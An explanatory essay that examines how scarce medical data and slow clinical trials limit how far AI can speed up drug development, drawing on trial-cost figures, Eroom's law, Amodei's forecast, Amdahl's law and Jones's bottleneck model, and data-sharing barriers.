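# How far data scarcity and slow validation limit AI's acceleration of medical research

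## How does a discovery become a treatment, and what speed-up is claimed for AI?

Drug development turns a finding about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It starts in the laboratory, moves to tests in animals and then in people, and ends with a regulator's decision. According to *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026), this usually takes 10 to 15 years or more, and about 90% of candidates fail in human trials. Artificial intelligence (AI) can already read, design and analyse much faster than people, and at least one leading developer forecasts up to a century of biological progress within a decade. Whether that happens depends a good deal on data about human biology and proof that a treatment works in patients, neither of which fast thinking supplies by itself.

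### From target to approved drug

Suppose researchers suspect that one enzyme drives the scarring in a lung disease. The enzyme is their target, the molecule a drug should act on. They first look for evidence that blocking it would help, for instance in diseased cells or patients' genes. Chemists then screen large collections of compounds against the enzyme, or design new ones on a computer, and keep altering the best until one binds well and shows no obvious toxicity. The team then tests that compound in several animal species, looking for harmful doses and signs of benefit.

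If the results are good enough, trials in people begin. Phase I trials test safety and dose in about 50 people on average. Phase II trials look for early evidence of benefit in about 235 patients. Phase III trials average 630 patients, and a company typically runs three to support its application to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These averages, and the figures in the table, come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which combined trial registries, FDA records, published estimates and thousands of negotiated trial contracts from 2000 to 2018.

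| Stage | Length (months) | Months from its start to the start of the next stage | Direct cost | Candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 31.2 | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase I | 27.8 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 34.0 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 38.0 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 (to approval) | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

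Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an 8.5% chance of approval from the start of preclinical work and about 12.5% from the start of Phase I, so roughly eight drugs enter human trials for each one approved. The highest share of candidates drops out in Phase II, the first substantial test of whether a drug helps patients. Nearly two in three stop there.

By these figures, a drug takes just under ten years to get from the start of preclinical work to approval, including a little over seven in trials and review. That is probably too short for today's drugs. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for the industry, reports a median of 10 years in 2025 for clinical development alone. That median had fallen from a peak of 10 years in 2022 to 9.7 in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive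 in Applied Clinical Trials. Part of the gap between Sertkaya and colleagues' figures and IQVIA's may come from the model Sertkaya and colleagues used, in which each phase starts before the previous one ends. The overlap is the same proportion in every disease area, which looks more like an assumption than a measurement. IQVIA's analysts instead find idle time between trials, which grew by three months according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Recruiting patients, another delay that does not come from the biology of a disease, also took longer, at 16.3 months in 2025 against 14.9 the year before.

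Success rates are disputed too. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, objected that earlier estimates rested on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases. Their own count covered more than 21,000 compounds. Rates also differ a lot by disease area, and sources disagree about them. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives respiratory drugs the lowest chance of approval from Phase I, at 4.5%, and drugs for blood diseases the highest, at 19.1%. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures for each stage imply almost 13% for respiratory drugs. Overall rates are steadier over the long run. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, gathered six decades of studies and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials had failed, with the peak in the 2000s and 2010s. Roland (2026),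 in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, sees no change across the industry in the latest year.

Filipova and colleagues also attribute about 77% of reported failures to biology: the drug did not work, did harm, or behaved badly in the body. They take this as a sign that animal tests predict human results poorly, and some of them belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments. A critic replied that poor decisions in clinical development, or the economics of the industry, could explain much of the failure. *Six decades of evidence*, the group's response, disputes that but does not claim a single cause. The figure shows that most reported failures had causes nobody foresaw in the laboratory, but it does not by itself show which better test would have caught them.

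The success rate also depends on whether one counts drugs or targets. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* starts from an estimate that 4 in 100 preclinical programmes yield a licensed drug, half the rate in the table. But companies develop more drugs against a target that works, and the median successful target ends up with two, so the success rate for targets may be nearer 2 in 100. At that rate, if programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of N programmes fail is (1 − 0.02)^N, so a sponsor needs about 114 programmes for a 90% chance of at least one success. For comparison, companies started 1,120 programmes for Alzheimer's disease between 1995 and 2014.

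Cost is the most disputed number, mainly because people count different things. Sertkaya and colleagues give three answers, all in 2018 dollars:

- A company spends $172.7 million in cash on one successful drug, including studies after approval.
- Adding the failures raises this to $515.8 million. The method divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage ever reaches the market, so $11.8 million of preclinical work becomes about $139 million.
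- Adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, at 11% a year, brings the total to $879.3 million.

Preclinical work makes up 7% of the first total and 40% of the last, because companies pay for it earliest and for the most candidates. Savings in discovery, where AI has so far had most of its use, are therefore worth more than the cash figures suggest. (The preclinical cost is itself soft, since it rests on a ratio from an older study.)

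Other estimates are far higher. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites two of them. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data from ten large companies and found a cost of about $2.8 billion. The samples explain some of the difference. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* notes that the set of 63 over-represents smaller companies and drugs for rare diseases. Published estimates range from $161 million to $4.54 billion per approved drug, according to The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a 2026 essay by a biotechnology investor. A forecast that quotes a single cost per drug therefore means very little unless it states what that cost includes.

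### Eroom's law

New drugs became more expensive to develop in the second half of the twentieth century, even though laboratory tools improved enormously. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an equity analyst, and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over six decades. They called the pattern Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell stresses that the number of approvals did not fall; it fluctuated around 20 to 30 a year while spending climbed. Over the same decades DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and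 computational chemistry spread widely, and some of these tools became orders of magnitude cheaper.

The decline ended around 2010. Drug approvals have roughly doubled since then, though Scannell calls the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall, and each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Genetics helped companies find drugs for rare diseases with a simple inherited cause, but helped much less with common diseases.

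Sources disagree about whether the law still holds. The Century of Biology cites a newer chart by Scannell in which the trend continues. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, accepts that efficiency has stabilised recently but treats the improvement as temporary. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which follows the largest companies, reports that the cost of bringing one late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. These companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. On this evidence, the long decline in efficiency has slowed and perhaps paused, but there is no sign of a reversal.

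The causes matter for AI because they determine which improvements would help. Scannell partly blames past success. Old drugs remain as effective as ever and become very cheap once their patents expire, so companies move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. Laboratory tests in cells and animals are also worst at predicting human results for these diseases. He argues that a more accurate laboratory model is generally worth more than the ability to test tens or hundreds of times as many compounds. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, whose work is discussed in The Century of Biology, mainly blames the rising cost of clinical trials and considers policy the strongest remedy. Scannell's emphasis on poor knowledge of disease is compatible with Teslo's on trial costs, and neither explanation centres on a shortage of new molecules.

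### Amodei's forecast

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100.

The forecast period starts only once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes this in part as millions of copies of one model, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed and able to operate laboratory equipment through a computer. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it was just a few years away.

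Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for a field with poor data, because analysis cannot improve the data. Amodei grants that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years changed it less than people had hoped. But the powerful AI he describes is a virtual biologist that would do everything a biologist does, not just analyse data. It would choose experiments, direct robots or human staff to carry them out, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students, and invent new methods of measurement.

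Amodei estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. These are usually new techniques for measuring living things or altering them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. He adds that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them in parallel. At ten a year, five to ten years would bring as many discoveries as 50 to 100 years at the old rate.

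This reasoning is based on ideas that succeeded. Amodei does not count the ones that seemed equally promising at the time and came to nothing, and an AI would have to test those as well. Development also takes time after a discovery is made. At the stage lengths in the table above, a drug that entered preclinical work on the first day of powerful AI would win approval almost ten years later, at the end of his window. His forecast therefore also depends on shorter trials, and he suggests about a year from end to end for drugs that work very well.

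Amodei rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that real-world data and social obstacles leave it with little to add. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine yields when other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He says the speed of the physical world, the lack of clean data and the complexity of living systems limit these returns in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. Human constraints, including regulation, add to these limits once trials begin.

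Amodei expects these limits to constrain research heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He does not expect them to disappear, because each experiment takes time and researchers must repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what logic alone cannot tell them. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year. He also concedes in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within the decade, people might not know it by then.

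### Missing data and slow proof

That footnote describes a different problem from the noisy measurements Amodei complains of elsewhere, although he treats the two as related. Niko McCarty's reply to Amodei, *Levers for Biological Progress*, begins to separate them for laboratory work. McCarty doubts that biology has datasets good enough for a powerful AI to show its full ability. Separately, he says the greatest bottleneck is probably the speed of experiments, since human cells divide only about once a day and copying a piece of DNA into cells can take a week. He leaves clinical trials aside, but the same distinction applies there, and the waits are much longer.

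Data scarcity means that the measurements required for research or a model have never been made, are too noisy to isolate a cause, or are held by a hospital or company that does not share them. Money, better instruments and new rules on access can ease the shortage, and many laboratories can work on it at once.

Slow validation refers to the long time it takes to learn whether a treatment works in people. A trial that measures five-year survival must follow patients for five years after the last one joins. More laboratories or better analysts can't shorten that wait unless someone finds a different outcome to measure that would show sooner whether the treatment works.

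Data scarcity and slow validation make each other worse. Trials are a main source of knowledge about what drugs do in patients, so slow trials keep that knowledge scarce. Because researchers know too little, they put weak drugs into trials, and Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to measure the small benefits of drugs that barely work.

Data scarcity and slow validation still call for different remedies. In the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, one in eight drugs entering Phase I wins approval, and trials and review take about seven years. If better data led to every one of those drugs being approved, with trials designed as they are now, companies would need one candidate per approved drug instead of eight. Costs would drop steeply, but each drug would still spend about seven years in trials and review. If trials instead took a single year and disease were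 as poorly understood as it is today, companies would get results sooner, but seven out of eight candidates would still fail.

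## How much can faster thinking speed up research that contains slow steps?

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a calculation faster helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to any process with several steps. If p is the share of the original time that the faster steps took, and s is how many times faster they have become, then

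overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-month laboratory project might involve six months of reading, planning and analysis and four months of growing cells and waiting for results. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four months. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, because only 0.6 months of thinking remain after it.

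### Jones's model

Amdahl's law counts only time. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model that starts from a research budget. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. The machines include AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. In this model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them for the price, and how strongly a weak task holds back the rest. The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), in the formula

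rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the amount of work done on each task. The value of θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a great success at one task makes up for failure at another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric average, and a single task left undone brings progress to zero. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic average. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend on the worst task alone.

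Jones mostly works with θ = −1, which gives the harmonic average of the tasks' speeds. This average depends on the total time the tasks take. Suppose a piece of research needs two tasks of one hour each. If a machine does the first task instantly, the second still takes an hour, so the research goes only twice as fast. The ordinary average of the two speeds would be infinite. Jones used the same example in an April 2026 talk, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published as *AI in Research & Development* (2026), saying that the harmonic average of one and infinity is two.

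The possible speedup depends on the machines' share of research. Labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, so Jones gives machines the remaining third. If all of those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, the product of two gains of 1.5. The first gain comes from removing a third of the burden, as in Amdahl's law. The second comes from moving the money spent on machines, whose work would now cost nothing, to the human tasks. Those tasks would then get the whole budget instead of two thirds of it.

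Much of the machine spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the gain drops to 1.44, but it rises steeply if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table shows the maximum gains for infinitely capable machines at θ = −1.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Ceiling if the budget moves to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if it does not |
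|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 9 | 3 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 | 15 |

The middle column gives Jones's own results, except for the 9. The 9 and the whole last column follow from his formula. The largest figures depend heavily on what is assumed about machines. The 225 holds only if microscopes, buildings and materials become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine spending becomes no more productive, the formula gives about 18.

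Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly what Amodei forecasts for biology. At θ = −1, AI cannot achieve this until it takes over about half of the human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Past that point, taking over more tasks quickly becomes more valuable than doing them better. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines must be 100 times as productive as today to make progress tenfold faster, but if it takes over 80%, they need to be only ten times as productive. Amodei's forecast therefore depends less on how intelligent the AI is than on his assumption that it would do everything a biologist does.

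Jones adds two reasons for caution about the longer run. His multiples describe the initial jump, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries become harder to make as a field advances. Lifespan also has bottlenecks, because people die when any one vital organ fails. Extending life greatly would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, and the slowest progress among these would limit the gain in lifespan.

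### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The ceilings depend heavily on θ. At θ = −½, which Jones also considers, the 2.25 becomes 3.4 and the 225 becomes 3,375. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) in effect assumes θ = 0. It multiplies cognitive labour by physical inputs and gives the labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research spending. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then raises the combined input about 25 times (100^0.7), and there is no ceiling. In a harmonic average with the same weights, the same increase would raise the combined input only 3.3 times, which is close to the ceiling.

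Jones's most direct evidence is a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields of science and technology, from how results varied with the people who worked on them. It appeared to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the median field. As Jones acknowledges, the study varied people, not machines. It measures how researchers' contributions combine, which is very indirect evidence of how much drug development depends on animal studies and trials.

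The rest of the evidence is historical. Researchers already have tools that far outperform people at important tasks, but progress did not speed up dramatically when they got them. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet Jones sees no comparable jump in the understanding of economies (though he admits that such understanding is hard to measure). He calls AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a huge achievement, but he does not expect it to make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps remain once the protein's shape is known. Charles Jones, another economist, calls such constraints "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times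 more productive.

These comparisons make a θ near 1 very hard to believe. However, they don't distinguish −1 from −½, and that difference greatly affects a forecast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far researchers' work can replace computing power for experiments in AI research, and it shows how uncertain such estimates are. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ). Extra thinking can make up for missing experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but it helps only up to a limit if the elasticity is below 1. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

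Using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they compared researchers with total computing power, which means that there is no bottleneck. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got a value indistinguishable from zero, which means that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Other models use an assumed value, such as the one between 0 and 1 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Because the result for AI companies depends so much on how experiments are counted, −1 is at best a reasonable guess for drug development.

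### Estimates for biomedical projects

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, used reported speed-ups instead of θ. They searched for publications up to March 2025 that quantified how much AI or automation had accelerated research, and found 16, containing 20 figures in total. Most speed-ups were either below 3-fold or very high, above 10-fold for laboratory work and above 50-fold for cognitive work such as reading, planning and analysis. The team therefore modelled current AI as making everything twice as fast, and a future, highly autonomous AI as making cognitive work 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast.

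The evidence behind these factors is uneven. Three of the eight figures for cognitive work come from consulting, professional writing and coding. One of the highest compares the eight minutes an AI system took to write an encyclopaedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours Wikipedia editors reported spending on theirs. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs automated laboratories for other researchers, claims to produce data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. But by its own figures, the time to publication only halves, from almost two years to one, because the other steps do not speed up nearly as much.

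Hebenstreit and colleagues then apply a simple formula, which is Amdahl's law written in months:

total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is the time that biological processes take, such as the growth of cells or tumours. The paper's example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which are non-compressible. Current AI would cut the project to 19.5 months. If only the cognitive work became 100 times as fast, the project would take 12.2 months. If the other 9 months of laboratory work also became 25 times as fast, the total would fall to 3.6 months, including the 3 non-compressible months. That is a tenfold speed-up.

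The result depends heavily on the figure of 3 non-compressible months, which the team chose for illustration. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months were non-compressible, the same AI would need 9.4 months, and the speed-up would be a little under fourfold. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect smaller gains for research in whole animals, where the waits are longer.

They also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led projects published in leading journals. These projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the example. The split was similar, with 73% of the time going to tasks the team classes as cognitive. That category includes publication, which took almost 14 months on average and consists largely of waiting. One study the team cites found that peer review takes 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. AI can shorten such waits only if journals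 change how they work.

The researchers were most doubtful about the largest speed-ups for the scientific work itself. All seven who answered the question thought a factor of 100 was too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. They found the factors more believable for ethics approval and writing papers. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months has to last three months.

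All eight respondents rated scientists' ability to absorb new results and tools as at least a moderate limit on AI. They were more divided on biological time and the quality of input data, but three called each of these crucial. Eight people are far too few for percentages, and the team had shown them the published speed-ups before asking, which may have pushed their answers upwards. Their doubts about experiments are still worth taking seriously because the respondents had run such projects from start to finish.

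### Using fewer slow steps

Jones's model and the formula from Hebenstreit and colleagues both assume that the list of tasks stays the same. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose not to model replacing experiments with computer simulation, or using AI to pick out the few experiments worth doing, because they considered such changes too hard to predict. They acknowledge that either could reduce the 3 months that dominate their result.

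Suppose a team improves a drug molecule in six rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months of experiments. The work takes 18 months. If AI makes the thinking instant, the work still takes 12 months, which by Amdahl's law is the limit for speeding up the thinking alone. But if the AI also chooses experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the work takes six months, even though each round of experiments still takes two.

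Whitfill and Wu describe the same possibility in AI research, where more careful design and small preliminary tests can replace some large experiments. Better planning could avoid some experiments in biology too. One of the eight researchers in the survey recalled that a team had spent 12 months of laboratory work trying to optimise the wrong thing, but was not sure that an AI with human-level judgement would have avoided the mistake.

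Better reasoning can replace an experiment only if existing knowledge already contains the answer, or enough of it to rule out the alternatives. If nobody has measured how a type of cell responds to a drug, for example, researchers still have to measure it. The number of rounds of slow experiments a project needs therefore depends partly on how much data already exists.

### Latency and throughput

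Some of the largest speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected come from doing more things at once. In one study, a robotic chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person would have managed. It processed 16 samples in parallel and ran day and night. The gain was mainly in throughput (the number of experiments completed per week or year) rather than latency (the time a single experiment takes from start to finish).

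For drugs, the difference can amount to a decade. Suppose an industry starts 10 programmes a year and each takes ten years, so that 100 are under way at any time and 10 finish each year. The table shows how many would finish after an AI arrives that allows ten times as many starts, halves the length of each new programme, or does both. Programmes already under way stay on their old schedule.

| Change | Finished in years 1–10 | Finished in years 11–20 |
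|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ten times as many starts | 100 | 1,000 |
| New programmes take five years | 150 | 100 |
| Both | 600 | 1,000 |

Starting ten times as many programmes changes nothing in the first decade but greatly increases results in the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that, for technology in general, fixed lags of a few years would delay a period of very fast progress but not cancel it. The delay matters a great deal for a patient who is ill now, or for a forecast with a window of five to ten years like Amodei's. Shorter programmes help sooner, but on their own they produce only a one-off increase as results arrive early, after which the industry returns to 10 a year.

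Jones's multiples measure progress per dollar, so they are closer to throughput than to latency. If a dollar buys twice as much progress, a funder can pay for twice as many programmes, but each may take as long as before. Shares of spending are also a poor guide to shares of time. In the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, preclinical work makes up 7% of the cash cost of a successful drug but more than a quarter of the time to approval.

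Testing many drugs at once can still shorten the wait for a first success. Suppose one candidate in eight works and each takes seven years to test. A company that tests them one after another would need 56 years on average to find a drug that works. If it tests 20 at once, it has a 93% chance of at least one success after seven years. This assumes that the candidates fail independently, which they won't if they all act on the same mistaken target. Testing 20 at once also requires 20 times as many patients at any one time. And running more programmes side by side doesn't help when researchers need to know why one drug failed before they can design the next.

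### The contrast with mathematics

Jones expects far larger gains in fields where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. Mathematical results from 2026 fit this view. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in December.

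A computer checked both of these results. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step without waiting for anything in the outside world. An AI can therefore try an argument, find the gap and try again many times in a day, and a wrong idea wastes only computing time. Even very large proofs can be formalized and checked quickly. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages.

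Experiments in AI research also run on computers, but they are slower to check because they use a lot of scarce computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list human judgement, computing power for experiments and high-quality data among the inputs that could hold the field back. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. That figure would have to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computing power, though they see signs that it is rising.

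Medicine is at the far end of this range. Only a trial in patients can confirm that a drug slows Alzheimer's disease. Before that trial, a correct hypothesis and a plausible wrong one can look much the same. An AI might propose a thousand targets for a disease overnight, but without data good enough to rank them, it mainly lengthens the queue for slow tests.

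## Which medical data exist, and why can so few of them be used together?

Hospitals, research programmes and drug companies have already recorded a great deal about human disease, but they keep their records separately, set different conditions for access and record information in different ways. A team studying why a drug helps some patients and not others might need genetic data from a biobank, individual results from several companies' trials and the participants' later hospital records. It would have to apply to each holder, and might then find that the datasets have no patients in common and use different definitions.

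### Where the data are

Health records cover more people than any other kind of medical data. They contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, scans and doctors' notes, which staff collect to treat and bill patients rather than for research. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, pools the records of more than 300 million patients, with names removed, in a database called Cosmos. Generally, only researchers at contributing organisations can use it. To use records from other sources, a researcher usually needs approval from an ethics committee and a separate agreement with each hospital, practice or insurer.

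Biobanks keep blood and other samples from volunteers, and information about their health. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 and has since sequenced nearly all of their genomes. Researchers anywhere, including those at companies, can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. They pay a fee and work on the biobank's own cloud platform. All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, aims for at least a million participants and deliberately recruits from groups that earlier studies left out. It approves researchers rather than individual projects. Once an institution has signed an agreement, its researchers register, complete some training and start work. In 2024 the programme reported a median of 29 hours from registration to access, so the rules a biobank sets partly determine how long researchers wait.

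Patient-level trial data are the individual measurements behind a trial's published averages. They are the best evidence of what a drug does, because a trial compares similar groups under controlled conditions. The sponsor, usually a company, decides who sees them. In Clinical Leader's *Before AI Can Transform Clinical Trials, It Needs More Patient Data*, Maddy Parsons of King's College London points out that trials typically collect what regulators need to judge safety and benefit. Trials seldom record the biology that might explain why one patient responded and another didn't.

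Companies' internal archives contain results from decades of laboratory tests on potential drugs. Ten companies in a joint project, described below, had 2.6 billion data points on 21 million molecules between them, according to *MELLODDY* (2022). Outsiders normally cannot apply for access to such data. Regulators receive detailed toxicity results when a company seeks approval, but *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, notes that these are typically not public either.

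Published papers and the public databases that go with them are the easiest store to reach. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, lists more than 38 million items, and anyone can read the abstracts, though publishers' licences often restrict the full text. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures measured in the laboratory, supplied the training data for AlphaFold. It is much less helpful for designing drugs. Of its more than 240,000 structures, only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. (Apheris is a company that sells software for training AI on data held in several places.)

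### Why the stores stay apart

Privacy law is the most familiar obstacle. Diagnoses, dates and postcodes can together identify a person even without a name, so European Union data protection law and US health privacy law restrict who may use medical records and for what. Even when patients consent, researchers may not get their records. All UK Biobank participants agreed to let researchers follow their health records, but for years the biobank could offer general-practice records for fewer than half the participants, because the practices that controlled the rest had not released them.

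Drug companies withhold data for a different reason, which is that patents do not yet protect most of their laboratory results, so they treat them as trade secrets (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that companies are often unwilling to share even compounds they have abandoned, so competitors may repeat the same mistakes. The amount of private data can be large compared with what is public. Five companies that recently trained a model together had 20,167 private structures of proteins bound to small molecules, about twice the number of Protein Data Bank structures that contain a drug.

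Two datasets may be incompatible even when a researcher has permission to use both. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give the example of cancer staging, which describes how far a tumour has spread. Registries use several staging systems that do not convert easily into one another. One of them, which US central registries must use, lets staff record missing information as negative. A patient whose lymph nodes were never examined can look the same in the data as one whose nodes were clear, so a study that combines registries may underestimate how advanced the cancers were. Laboratory data can also be hard to combine, because companies testing compounds against the same protein typically use different procedures, as Oldenhof and colleagues found, and their results are not directly comparable.

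Other results never come out. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, including 41% on time.

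The missing results are disproportionately unfavorable. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 FDA-registered antidepressant trials with what journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A reader of the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. An AI that learned only from those papers would have made the same mistake.

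Finally, scientists get little credit for sharing. Cleaning and documenting a dataset takes time, and the benefit goes mostly to whoever uses it next, who may be a rival. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, wrote to the researchers behind about 1,800 papers who had promised to provide their data on request. Only 7% provided them.

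### Sharing platforms and European law

Platforms such as Vivli and the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project let outside researchers request patient-level trial data. An applicant submits a research question and an analysis plan. Reviewers assess the proposal, the applicant's institution signs an agreement on how the team may use the data, and the team usually works inside a secure online environment. Johnson & Johnson has handed decisions about its trials to YODA, while on Vivli the company that supplied the data often has a say in who gets access.

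These platforms have made thousands of trials available, but Navar, Pencina and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data*, found that researchers had requested only about 16% of the 3,255 trials on three platforms by the end of 2015. That count covers only the platforms' first years. Still, requiring a separate application for each question suits a statistician with a specific hypothesis much better than an AI looking for patterns across every trial of a disease. Pooling works best when a group has a definite purpose, as when researchers combined osteoporosis trials to test whether bone density predicts fractures.

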